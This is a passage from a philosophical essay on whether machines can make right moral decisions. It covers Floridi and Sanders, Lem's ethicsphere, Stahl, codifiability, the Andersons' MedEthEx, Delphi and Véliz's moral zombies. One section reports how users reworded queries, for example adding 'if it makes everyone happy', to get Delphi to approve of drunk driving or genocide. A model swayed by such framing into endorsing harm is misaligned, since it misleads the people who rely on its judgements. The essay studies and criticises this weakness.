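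Whether such an agent is good or evil depends on a threshold. A formula *f* combines the observed values into one number. The agent is good if *f* never exceeds a tolerance *t*, and evil if it does. For an email filter that learns its owner's preferences, *f* could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If the tolerance is 2%, a filter that misfiles 15 messages in 1,000 is good, and one that misfiles 25 is evil. It makes no difference whether the 15 were advertisements or letters from an oncologist, unless somebody builds that difference into *f*. Floridi and Sanders leave the tolerance to human ethical judgement, so a mindless agent can meet a moral standard, but people have to set it.

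They also agree that blaming a program would be ridiculous, so they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for any good or evil of which it is the source. To be *responsible* as well, and so to deserve praise or blame, it needs the relevant intentions. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of something good when it finds a buried climber, though for the dog it is a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but did not know whom he was killing. When a program does harm, people can repair, isolate or delete it without blaming it, much as antivirus software deals with an infected file.

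This use of "accountable" is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility and accountability are intertwined and sometimes overlap. Most people would expect someone accountable to be able to give an account of what they did, but Floridi and Sanders require only that the agent caused it.

### Acting as if

Allen and colleagues reach a similar practical position without redefining agency. They postpone the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and ask engineers to make machines that act "as if they were moral agents". They disagree among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but agree that engineers can work on its behaviour either way.

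One approach they describe is to treat ethics as additional constraints on a program. Some would be absolute, while others could give way to competing goals. This would produce a "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. The Munich planner's treatment of the man fleeing his pursuer shows what can happen outside those bounds.

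Their claim is weaker than the conclusion that no awareness is needed, because they leave open whether emotions, a sense of self or awareness of other people's feelings will prove essential. They think the only way to find out is to try to build the machines. They also write that a system must be "cognizant" of possible harmful consequences to minimise harm. Winfield's robot meets this requirement in that its predictions of harm change its moves, though this is a thinner sense of "cognizant" than the recognition the word suggests.

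A judge could test whether a machine had succeeded by reading pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one a person's and one a machine's, with all identifying details removed. The machine would fail if the judge identified it more often than chance. Allen and colleagues worry that behaving indistinguishably from people may be too low a standard. The test is also flawed because a machine that behaved noticeably better than people would fail.

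### A planet where nobody can land a slap

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined an extreme form of this kind of engineering in *Wizja lokalna* (1982), known in English as *Observation on the Spot*. The traveller Ijon Tichy visits a planet where the state of Luzania has filled its surroundings with intelligent machines too small to see. Together they form the "ethicsphere", which is supposed to make moral rules as hard to break as the laws of physics.

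The director of the institute in charge invites Tichy to slap him. Tichy swings, and the sleeve of his jacket goes rigid. He takes off the jacket, and his shirt begins to stiffen too. When he tries again stripped to the waist, his feet shoot out from under him as if on ice. The director explains that an intention to attack releases adrenaline, tightens the muscles and alters the electric charge of the skin, and that the machines respond to these changes.

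*Betryzacja i etykosfera* (Kobiela, 2022) divides the machines' work into identifying an act as forbidden and then neutralising it. They detect violence from bodily signs of aggression in the attacker and fear in the victim, so in theory they would not interfere with a well-matched sadomasochistic couple. Lem expected finer versions of the lie detector to distinguish sport, play and sex from assault with increasing reliability. The machines also cushion collisions and break down poisons, which takes chemistry and mechanics but no judgement of motives.

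The machines do not need to understand why hitting people is wrong to do this. They do not decipher the thoughts that make one shove malicious and another kind. A father who grabs his terrified daughter's arm to pull her away from a runaway cart would show many of the signs of an attacker, and she would show those of a victim. If the machines stopped him, no one in Luzania would be harmed, because they would also stop the cart.

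That power makes the ethicsphere's task easier than the Munich planner's. It can usually protect everyone at once, so it seldom has to decide whose safety matters more. The ethicsphere is an extreme case of detection and enforcement, but it does little of the weighing described in the second premise.

Lem was uneasy about the ethicsphere's effect on the people inside it. He described Luzania as a society under synthetic guardianship, where people behave well because they are compelled to, not because they have internalised morality. In the novel, a computer simulating Bertrand Russell compares the machines to countless invisible straitjackets. Some inhabitants take trips to a neighbouring country that has no ethicsphere. Others kidnap Tichy and try to kill him, since the machines have little experience of visitors from another planet. Kobiela reports that another critic, Kucharczyk, considers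 this arrangement morally worse than the treatment in Lem's *Return from the Stars*, which removes aggression altogether, because the Luzanians keep their aggressive impulses but can never act on them successfully.

Kobiela thinks the comparison with prison goes too far, because the ethicsphere only stops people's attacks from succeeding and doesn't take away their freedom. A character in the novel asks whether it isn't better if nobody can turn anyone into a lampshade, and doesn't mind if people who need others to suffer are unhappy. Lem, who came from a Jewish family and had to hide during the German occupation of Lwów, did not dismiss that view. He concluded that whether such guardianship is worth accepting can't be answered in the abstract.

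Kobiela sees the ethicsphere as a safety system and thinks "securitosphere" would be a better name for it. On this view, critics who complain that it does not improve anyone's character are judging it by the wrong standard. That seems right, but the ethicsphere also shows that preventing wrongs does not require a moral outlook. It keeps the director from being slapped even though the machines have no moral outlook and the would-be attacker need not have a good one.

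### Borrowed intentions

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing ethics, objects to calling such machines moral agents. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she accepts that computers behave, that the causes of their behaviour can be internal, and that the effects can help or harm people. But she argues that they lack an *intending* to act, the mental state from which an action begins. In a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she calls this "the locus of freedom" because it explains how two agents with the same beliefs and desires can act differently.

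Johnson calls computer systems moral entities, not neutral tools, because human intentions shape what they do even when no human is present. Designers build their purposes into a system, and users add their own when they run it. LADYBIRD, for instance, combines Bendel's intention to spare beetles with the homeowner's intention to have a clean floor.

Floridi and Sanders had already answered an objection of this kind by arguing that a test for moral agency should not rely on intentions, because nobody can observe another agent's intentions directly. In their view, intentions matter later, when people ask who deserves blame. The philosopher Vincent Müller, writing for AI4Europe (2021), calls such reasoning from behaviour a "behaviourist trap". If someone screams after a brick falls on her foot, it is fair to conclude that she is in pain, because she is built like other people. With machines,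 he thinks, the same inference ignores the mechanism inside. He writes out a car's rule for braking in symbols and points out that a toaster could run on the same rule, even though burning the toast makes no difference to the toaster.

Müller is right about the hospital camera. It cannot distinguish a person from a program because it records so little, and a look inside the program might settle the matter at once. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes the related point that, from the designer's point of view, a machine controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility for it. Learning machines are harder for Johnson to deal with, since they may do things that neither their makers nor their users intended. But this does not show that the machine intended them, since some events, such as landslides, are not intended by anyone.

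Even if Johnson is right about all this, a car that brakes because of its designers' intentions still stops before it reaches the child. The car would not be the author of the decision in the way a driver would be, but the decision could still be the right one.

### The old lady on the pavement

Bernd Carsten Stahl's objection is more serious because it casts doubt on whether a computer can make the ethical decision at all. His *Information, Ethics, and Computers* responds to *Artificial Evil* and to the proposal to test machines by conversing with them about morality. Stahl defines information as data with meaning, and argues that computers process only the data and so cannot tell which of the countless facts about a situation are morally relevant.

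In Stahl's example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. Perhaps a reckless skater was about to hit her, she had asked for a push, the person wanted a lorry to run her over, or a passing bird startled them. Each additional fact could change the verdict, and Stahl says no algorithm can determine in advance which facts will matter. He thinks people can work it out because they share a life with others in which such events already have a meaning. He borrows from Wittgenstein the idea that people learn what words mean by taking part in their use.

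Stahl does not think this limit is permanent. He suggests a machine might acquire meaning if it had a body, could learn, and grew into human conversation much as a child does. In 2004 he thought a computer was unlikely to pass the conversational test soon. Language models have since learned to discuss cases like the old lady's fluently without a body or a childhood, so at least part of what he expected to require a shared life can be learned from text.

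His point about relevance does not depend on that forecast. It applies to any machine whose designers fixed the list of features beforehand, as the Munich planner's did. But it does not show that a machine must grasp meaning to decide well. In a narrow task, people can work out much of what is relevant in advance. An automatic door that reopens when it touches something does not need to understand why a person is standing there. Stahl's objection therefore limits how many situations the second premise covers, especially where an unexpected fact could reverse the verdict.

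### Is a spam filter a moral agent?

Many readers suspect that Floridi and Sanders win their case by changing the meaning of "moral agent". On the usual meaning described by Brey (2014), normal adults are moral agents because they have a developed capacity for moral reasoning, and other people expect them to use it, while young children and animals are not moral agents. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* adds that accountability is central to the term and makes sense only for conscious beings, who can feel pride and shame. Carissa Véliz also holds that moral agency requires sentience, while Jen Semler argues that it can exist without consciousness. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, finds the level of abstraction that Floridi and Sanders use for morality "too artificial and too simple".

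Their own examples support him. In one that they admit is a little contrived, a version of Menace plays in a commercial game and behaves unethically if it still loses after enough practice, because losing could ruin the product's sales. LADYBIRD decides whether a beetle lives, and the Munich planner decides how much danger a cyclist faces, but neither counts as an agent because neither changes its own rules. A spam filter that learns does count. Whether a machine learns while in use has little to do with whether its decisions matter morally.

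Floridi and Sanders call the wider class of moral agents the "cost" of their approach, and they think it is worth accepting. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible, so moral assessment need not involve blame. And when no one person caused a harm, as can happen with software built by large teams, treating the program as the accountable source at least helps people identify what to repair. Floridi has kept to the general idea. Striano's *Can artificial agents act?* cites a 2023 article in which Floridi describes AI, including ChatGPT, as agency without intelligence.

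The practical advice is sensible, but it does not depend on the new definition. If their proposal replaced "moral agent" with "learning system that can do good or harm" throughout, engineers would still monitor, isolate and delete the same programs. The numbered argument does not support the definition either, because its premises concern how a machine can reach the right decision, and none of them implies that anything that reaches it is a moral agent. Stahl remarks that if producing useful results were enough for morality, a working water tap would be moral.

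The conclusion about decisions is better supported. Neither Johnson's objection nor the dispute over definitions affects it, and Stahl's objection doesn't defeat it where people, or some process they have set up, can make the relevant features detectable in advance. In those situations, a machine that only tracks these features can produce right decisions. Calling the machine a moral agent would not improve its decisions, and Stahl notes the risk that people will use its moral status as an excuse to evade their own responsibility. If a hospital's program kills a patient, the hospital can switch it off and look for the fault without deciding whether it was a moral agent, but will still have to ask who put the program on the ward.

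## Can moral judgement be written as rules, or learned without them?

Stahl doubted that anyone could list in advance every fact that might matter morally. Some philosophers think that even a complete list would not be enough, because the moral significance of each fact depends on the others. They reject *codifiability*, the thesis that a finite set of rules can capture correct moral judgement in a form that a person or machine could apply without further judgement. If they are right, designers cannot make a machine decide moral questions well in general just by writing rules for it.

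### The same pleasure, for and against

Pleasure counts in favour of some acts but not others. If a man plays the piano for a friend who cannot leave her bed, her enjoyment is a reason for him to play. But suppose a gang humiliates a stranger in the street and streams it to people who enjoy watching. The viewers' enjoyment does not excuse the act and arguably makes it worse. A machine that added up scores of −50 for the stranger's suffering and +1 for each viewer's pleasure would give the humiliation −30 with 20 viewers and +10 with 60, so it would rate the act as good if enough people watched.

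The designer could add that pleasure in another person's suffering counts against an act. But circus audiences laugh when a clown takes a painful fall, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. The designer could then make an exception for people who have agreed to suffer, but this would excuse the gang if they paid a man desperate for rent money to suffer. A shorter rule would be that only innocent pleasures count in an act's favour. That may well be true, but telling which pleasures are innocent takes moral judgement, so the machine could not apply the rule.

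The philosopher John McDowell thought any code would run into this kind of trouble. In a 1979 essay that John Danaher quotes on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". However subtle the rules are, he argues, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that people do not need general principles to judge well, a view called particularism.

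In one of Dancy's examples, which Sanwoolu (2025) discusses, causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a legal punishment for an offence, but it is wrong after all if the court convicted the person unjustly. Each new fact reverses the moral judgement, although the earlier facts are still true.

Examples like these defeat simple rules, but not necessarily longer ones. A programmer could cover Dancy's three steps with the rule that causing pain is wrong unless it is the lawful punishment of someone justly convicted. Dancy could answer with a punishment far too severe for the offence, the programmer could add a clause about proportion, and so on. McDowell claims that the exceptions would never run out, but no number of examples can prove that. Danaher finds the claim plausible but isn't certain of it.

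### An objection to programmed machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human in control. A robot runs on step-by-step instructions, so it could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could reduce moral judgement to instructions, and they think nobody can. They leave open what judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. They think no computer, current or future, could have any of these.

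Danaher replies that programmers do not have to write morality into the instructions. They can instead write instructions for learning from sample cases, much as Menace's rule for adding and removing beads contained no strategy for noughts and crosses. The objection therefore applies to LADYBIRD and the Munich planner, whose designers wrote out what matters, but not to all machines.

A learning machine also makes it less clear what "uncodifiable" means. A trained machine is still a finite list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them. If it always agreed with a good judge, moral judgement would, strictly speaking, be codifiable, although no human could read the code as a moral outlook. McDowell's supporters could accept this and say they only meant that nobody can write the rules down, but then uncodifiability would be no obstacle to building the machine. Or they could say that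 no mechanical procedure will always agree with a good judge. That is a prediction about performance, so evidence from actual learning systems is relevant.

A machine with no moral judgement might make fewer mistakes than a person. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues partly accept this argument and rely on a second objection, that the machine would not be acting for the right reasons.

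### Learning from a few cases

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn morality without principles. A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections until the outputs match the answers the trainer supplies. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini tried out Dancy's suggestion with a very small network. Its inputs were short descriptions of cases in which one person killed another or let them die, including the motive and the consequences. Guarini labelled each training case acceptable or unacceptable but supplied no principles. The network could then give plausible verdicts on cases it had not been trained on.

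Guarini did not conclude that people can do without principles, because he thought principles best explained how people revise their verdicts. Someone may notice that she has condemned one act and excused a very similar one, look for a difference that would justify this, and change her mind if she finds none. He also helped his network considerably by deciding in advance that motives and consequences were worth describing and that details such as the colour of the killer's shirt were not.

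Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine to learn a principle for choosing between conflicting duties. They started from W. D. Ross's theory that people have several duties, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises, each of which is binding unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons designed a medical program, MedEthEx, to infer one from cases on which ethicists agree.

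Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, explain the method with one of the Andersons' cases. A patient is due to take a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. When the system reminds her, she doesn't want it. Should the system notify the person overseeing her care? The Andersons score each option by how far it satisfies or violates three duties:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
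|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

They take "do not notify" to be the correct answer, relying on the work of two biomedical ethicists. The program collects cases like this and searches for a condition on the scores that fits all the verdicts. Suppose a second case is the same except that missing the dose would be dangerous, so notifying scores +2 for avoiding harm and not notifying scores −2. If the ethicists now say "notify", the program can infer that preventing serious harm outweighs the patient's refusal. It would need more cases to determine how serious the harm has to be.

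From a set of medical cases, the Andersons' program arrived at the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. People can read this principle and argue with it, which they could not do with the connections in Guarini's network.

In their later system, GenEth, even the list of duties could be revised. An ethicist entered cases one by one, and sometimes two cases had identical scores but opposite verdicts. This meant the description of the cases was missing something, so the ethicist had to add a new feature or a finer scale. Unlike the Munich planner, GenEth could therefore detect that something morally relevant was missing, but a person still had to identify what it was.

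Hooker and Kim object that both programs are only as reliable as the intuitions they learn from. They cite evidence that ethicists' intuitions are not much better than other people's, although they acknowledge that the studies looked at whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not at the intuitions themselves. They also point out that the method gives no answer where ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines should not decide such cases. That works for a program that gives advice, but not for a self-driving car that is about to hit someone, because the car has to act even if ethicists disagree about what it should do.

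Hooker and Kim also argue that the score for a wrong would have to depend on how many people benefit from it. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, the program would have to score the wrong to the manager at −10,001 to prevent this, while −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This assumes that the program adds up the scores. The medical principle sets conditions instead, so it does not have this problem. But the cases behind it each concern a single patient, so the program can't learn from them what to do when thousands of people are affected.

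### Learning from a crowd

Delphi learned from far more people and covered a far wider range of situations. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they took a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. Given a phrase such as "helping a friend", Delphi returned a rating (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short comment, such as "it's good" or "it's rude".

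Most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated white Americans doing paid work online. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team asked the workers for judgements rather than principles. The project tests John Rawls's early proposal, made in 1951, that a philosopher could find the patterns in people's moral views by collecting their verdicts on many cases.

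Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, reported that Delphi matched the crowd's verdict on 92.8% of examples held out of its training. OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when the prompt included some examples. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. The comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on an enormous number of judgements from the same collection. But it reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of them, which suggests that the underlying language model had already learned much of what it needed.

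Delphi also responded to context in a way that a short list of rules could not. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Nobody had written a rule about when pleasing someone justifies an action. The team tested this ability on 259 situations of varying complexity. Whenever extra context changed people's verdicts, Delphi's moved in the same direction, though not always by the same amount.

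### How to get Delphi to approve of genocide

The public soon found that small changes of wording could reverse Delphi's verdicts. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi condemned drunk driving but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make it approve of almost anything, including genocide. Its verdicts on money were also erratic. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it accepted spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents, but not $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* notes that it rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable.

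Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that fixing such mistakes would not fix the underlying problem, because a system like Delphi can at best predict what one group of people would say at one time. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average is often close to the truth, because the ox has an actual weight and errors in both directions cancel out. But averaging moral opinions in a society where most people are prejudiced against Roma would reproduce the prejudice. People have often improved their moral views because a minority argued against the majority, and an average of opinions contains no reasons that a minority could dispute.

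They also found that the training data mixes morality with other things. Delphi gave the same verdict, "it's bad", on drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy and on helping a friend spread fake news. Jiang and colleagues included manners and other social norms on purpose, citing research in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between these and morality. Even if there is no sharp boundary, most people can see that drinking the soy milk is unwise and helping spread fake news is wrong, a difference that Delphi's verdicts don't show.

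Yejin Choi, who led the project, thought some of the criticism was irrational. In GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, she said that teaching a system about norms doesn't make it an authority, just as teaching a child right from wrong doesn't make the child one. The 2025 paper likewise describes Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of American participants, and says it is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions.

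Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is issuing a moral verdict, whatever its makers call it. A label such as "most of our respondents would call this wrong" would have removed much of the confusion, but it would not have covered every use of Delphi. Other researchers used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game, where its predictions about people's opinions served as the standard for what the agents should do.

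The team also tried to correct Delphi's mistakes. They tested it on about 8,000 statements that groups of people have certain human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and its answers contradicted 1.3% of them. With "should have" in place of "have", the figure was only 0.2%, perhaps because the first wording can be read as a claim about how the world is. They then paid people to correct Delphi's answers to tens of thousands of the public's queries and trained a new version, Delphi+, on the results. On the same two sets of statements, its error rates were 0.7% and 0.1%.

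Another version of Delphi reintroduced written rules. It split a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, collected Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, and added verdicts from ten general principles, including "do not kill". It then chose the answer that left the fewest contradictions. This improved its results on deliberately difficult queries by 3.7% and worsened them on ordinary ones by 2%. McDowell expected rules to fail in unusual cases, but Delphi's learned judgement failed there too, and a simple rule against killing helped somewhat.

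### Can a transformer exercise practical judgement?

Another approach is to keep one general rule and let a learning system work out how it applies. Kant's rule is to act only on a *maxim* (the principle behind one's action) that one could will everyone to follow. The verdict depends on how one describes the maxim. In an example from Hooker and Kim, an ambulance driver with no emergency uses the siren because heavy traffic would make him late for a meeting with his boss. If that is his whole maxim, it passes, because the situation is so rare that the city wouldn't notice if everyone acted on it. But if he would use the siren whenever it was important to be on time, his maxim fails, because the city would soon stop the practice. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that fits the driver's real reasons, but someone still has to work out what those reasons are.

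Some readers of Kant say that we use practical judgement to see which facts belong in the maxim. In Sanwoolu's example, someone promises under duress to pay Toby $5,000. "I should keep my promises" seems to settle the matter if the duress is left out. Practical judgement lets the person see that the duress is relevant, and the maxim becomes that one may break promises made under duress, which everyone could follow.

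Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, have a functional equivalent of this ability. A transformer processes each word in the light of the others, giving some more influence than others, so it can treat "lies" differently in "speak no lies" and "he lies down". Sanwoolu compares this to a person fitting a particular case under the right general rule.

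Sanwoolu tested Google's Gemini in 2024 by telling it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asking it to state and assess his maxim as a Kantian would. It first answered that Harry was willing to waste energy and that not everyone could do the same. When she asked for other possible maxims, one of its suggestions was that he might not be able to afford a better oven. Sanwoolu counts this as a simulation of sensitivity to relevant facts. She adds that Gemini reasoned mostly about bad consequences, which is not how Kant would have argued, and that this kind of pattern recognition is not evidence of moral deliberation. In *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (Niccum, 2025), she accepts that AI systems are not moral agents and compares them to children who copy honest behaviour before they understand it.

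Her claim is modest, but the evidence for it is thin. She had not told Gemini that Harry was poor. Gemini suggested poverty as a possibility after she asked for alternatives, which is easier than noticing unprompted that one fact in a long story changes the moral judgement. The ability to use context is also not specifically moral, since a transformer needs it just as much to translate a recipe. Delphi is also built on a transformer, and it gave far too much weight to the context "if it makes everyone happy". Later models may do better, but the evidence would have to come from testing them on moral cases, not from the design they share.

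### Adam and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that no amount of training could make a machine moral. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live for another decade in worse health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out what a mortgage will cost, and Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Brian and Charles are sensible to do this, but Adam has hardly thought about his father.

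Sparrow attributes the difference to moral problems being personal. Anyone could do Brian's sums for him, but Adam's decision remains his own even if he follows advice, and so does any remorse. The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice may have *moral authority*, which comes from their life and character, so a sentence that is profound when they say it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life to give its words authority. Sparrow concludes that there is no body of ethical truths on which to train a machine, and that its decisions would not be decisions *for* the machine, because it could not feel remorse about them.

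This explains well why Adam should not sleep so soundly, but it does not show that the app's answer was wrong. Sparrow believes that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that nobody can make a decision right just by approving of it. If so, a sentence on a tea towel can be true. He says that the main principles of ethics would fit on a short handout, but that reading it would not make anyone a better person.

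Sparrow also accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. His argument is a reason for Adam not to hand over his decision and for anyone not to call the app wise. Like Johnson's point about intentions, it doesn't settle whether a machine can reach the right decision.

### The right verdict for what reason?

Delphi's verdicts on the bear show that a system can learn to track a morally relevant difference that nobody wrote into its rules, but they don't show that it recognised the child's life as a moral reason. Delphi might have represented the danger to the child as something that can justify killing an animal, or it might have learned that people tend to approve of phrases containing "to save a child". Either would produce the right answer about the bear and could produce a high score on new examples from the same crowd.

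The rewordings are more informative because they help show whether Delphi was responding to a phrase or to a moral reason. A person who understood why genocide is wrong would not be reassured to hear that it makes everyone happy, if only because "everyone" includes the victims. Delphi changed its verdict, which suggests that it was responding to the phrase in this case. Still, Hooker and Kim note that irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions too, and nobody concludes from this that people never recognise a moral reason.

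Eliminating the mistakes would not settle the question either. Delphi+ learned from the kinds of query that Delphi had answered wrongly, and made about half as many errors on the human-rights statements. We cannot tell from its verdicts alone whether it came closer to representing why people have those rights or learned which answers people wanted to such questions.

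## Does grasping what matters morally require feeling?

Users could get Delphi to approve of genocide, which horrifies most people, and Delphi presumably felt nothing. Some philosophers would connect its mistake with its lack of feeling, because they think people grasp what is wrong with an act partly by feeling something about it. If they are right, a machine without feelings will lack recognition or understanding of what matters morally, however many examples it learns from. Others think that humans usually gain recognition and understanding through feelings, but that a machine could gain them in another way.

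### Two ways of seeing what matters

The philosopher Laurence Blum describes John and Joan sitting on a subway train. A woman is standing near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John knows she is there but pays her little attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. Joan sees something morally relevant that John misses. *Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) distinguishes two things this could mean.

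*Contentful moral perception* is experiencing a moral property itself, as one experiences a colour or a shape. A forester may look at a tree and simply see a Scots pine. In the same way, someone who comes across a gang setting fire to a cat might see the cruelty as directly as the flames. This idea is controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* discusses two common objections: moral properties have no characteristic look, and they do not seem to cause anything, whereas a tree causes what the forester sees. (Defenders point out that, on some theories of colour, a chair's brownness doesn't cause anyone to see brown either. Other properties of the chair do.)

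*Attentional moral perception* is less demanding. A person has it if her attention tends to go to the features that make acts right or wrong, and this influences her moral judgements. These features can be ordinary. When a driver goes through a red light and hits a pedestrian, it matters morally that the light was red, although redness is not a moral property.

Vance and Werner draw their evidence from psychology experiments. In one, words flashed on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, and people identified moral words such as "victim" more often than non-moral words of similar length and frequency. In another, people had to say which half of a screen had more dots, but on some trials they earned money for naming a particular side, whichever side had more dots. On those trials they looked less at the places where dots were missing. Looking there would have shown them that they were cheating.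 In a third, people had 1.5 seconds to accept or reject a division of money. Their generosity depended on whose share they saw first, even when the experimenters chose the order at random.

Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, argues that thinking explains more of this evidence than perception does. That seems right for the words at least, since nobody can respond to "victim" without knowing what it means. She also argues that what people attend to depends on which information comes to mind most readily. In her view, prejudiced people organise information too much around social categories, while good people organise it around moral ones.

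A machine's designers can direct its attention. The students' hedgehog-sparing mower, for example, directs its image recognition at whatever is warm. This is a simple case of what Vance and Werner call *functional salience*, or priority in a system's processing. *Phenomenal salience* is the way a thing stands out in someone's experience. Their definition of attentional moral perception mentions experience, so a mower that experiences nothing does not strictly qualify. But it has functional salience, the part that affects decisions, without representing the hedgehog's death as cruel or wrong. A machine can therefore attend to what matters morally while only tracking it.

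### What Tolstoy saw in Paris

As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that executions were sometimes justified because they served human progress. Then he watched one in Paris. He saw the head part from the body, heard them thump into the box, and was certain that no theory of progress could justify it.

Hutton (2023) uses this story in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* to show the limits of attention. Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine did. If watching an execution had only drawn his attention to those facts, he could have kept applying his theory to them. But he gave up the theory, so the experience must have included something that conflicted with it. Hutton thinks this was horror, an emotion that presented the execution as wrong.

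Joan's case has a similar gap, because someone can notice that a woman is uncomfortable without thinking that they ought to offer her a seat. Hutton argues that, apart from a few trivial exceptions, no set of purely non-moral facts entails a moral conclusion, so something else has to connect them, and emotions can do this. Being angry about a remark partly involves taking it as an offence, which gives the angry person some reason to believe it was one. Emotions also draw on memory and background knowledge, which helps when the relevant facts are not visible, as when a politician uses an innocent-sounding phrase with a racist history. Hutton thinks emotions even explain attention, since an emotion keeps a person's attention on its object while she takes in the details.

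In machines, the connection between predicting harm and preventing it comes from people. Winfield's robot prevents the falls it predicts because its designers gave falling a score of 10, and no number of falls would change that score. Even the Andersons' GenEth could only detect conflicts between verdicts that an ethicist had supplied, whereas Tolstoy produced the conflicting verdict himself. A machine that only tracks has nothing that could conflict with its moral starting points in this way, so they stay the same until somebody changes them.

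It is less clear that the conflicting verdict has to be a feeling. People also change their minds after hearing an argument or, as Guarini observed, after comparing similar cases. Feelings can also be wrong, as in Hutton's example of people brought up to feel moral disapproval of harmless but unusual sexual preferences. Hutton also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty at the thought of turning in his friend Jim, a runaway slave, although he believes he ought to. But in Mark Twain's novel, Huck feels guilty about helping Jim escape too, so he could not have known from guilt alone which was right.

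Hutton replies that beliefs based on emotions can still be reliable if people watch for signs that an emotion is misplaced. This is a good reply, but watching for those signs takes judgement, which need not be a feeling. Hutton makes a strong case that learning morality from experience requires some state with moral content, and that in people this state is often an emotion. He doesn't show that the state must be an emotion in every possible mind.

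### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but would never feel compassion or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are like moral zombies in the limited range of tasks where they replace people, and that neither can be moral agents. Her argument turns on *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

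1. A being that cannot feel pleasure or pain does not know what it is to be hurt.
2. A being without this knowledge cannot value anything, including other people's wellbeing.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
5. So a being without sentience is not a moral agent.

Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to that reason, because it has never felt pain. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction and has no wish to relieve her aching arms. At most, its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers showing their importance, which fairly describes the Munich planner.

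According to Véliz, people who have felt some pleasure and pain can sympathise with kinds of pain they haven't felt. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

The second premise is the most doubtful. A torturer knows what pain feels like and does not mind causing it, so caring about other people's pain takes more than knowing what pain is like. Véliz can accept this, since she says only that sentience is necessary, not sufficient. But she still has to show that nothing could care without having felt something. She relies on Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without passions. Her opponents can agree that an agent needs desires but deny that desires have to be felt.

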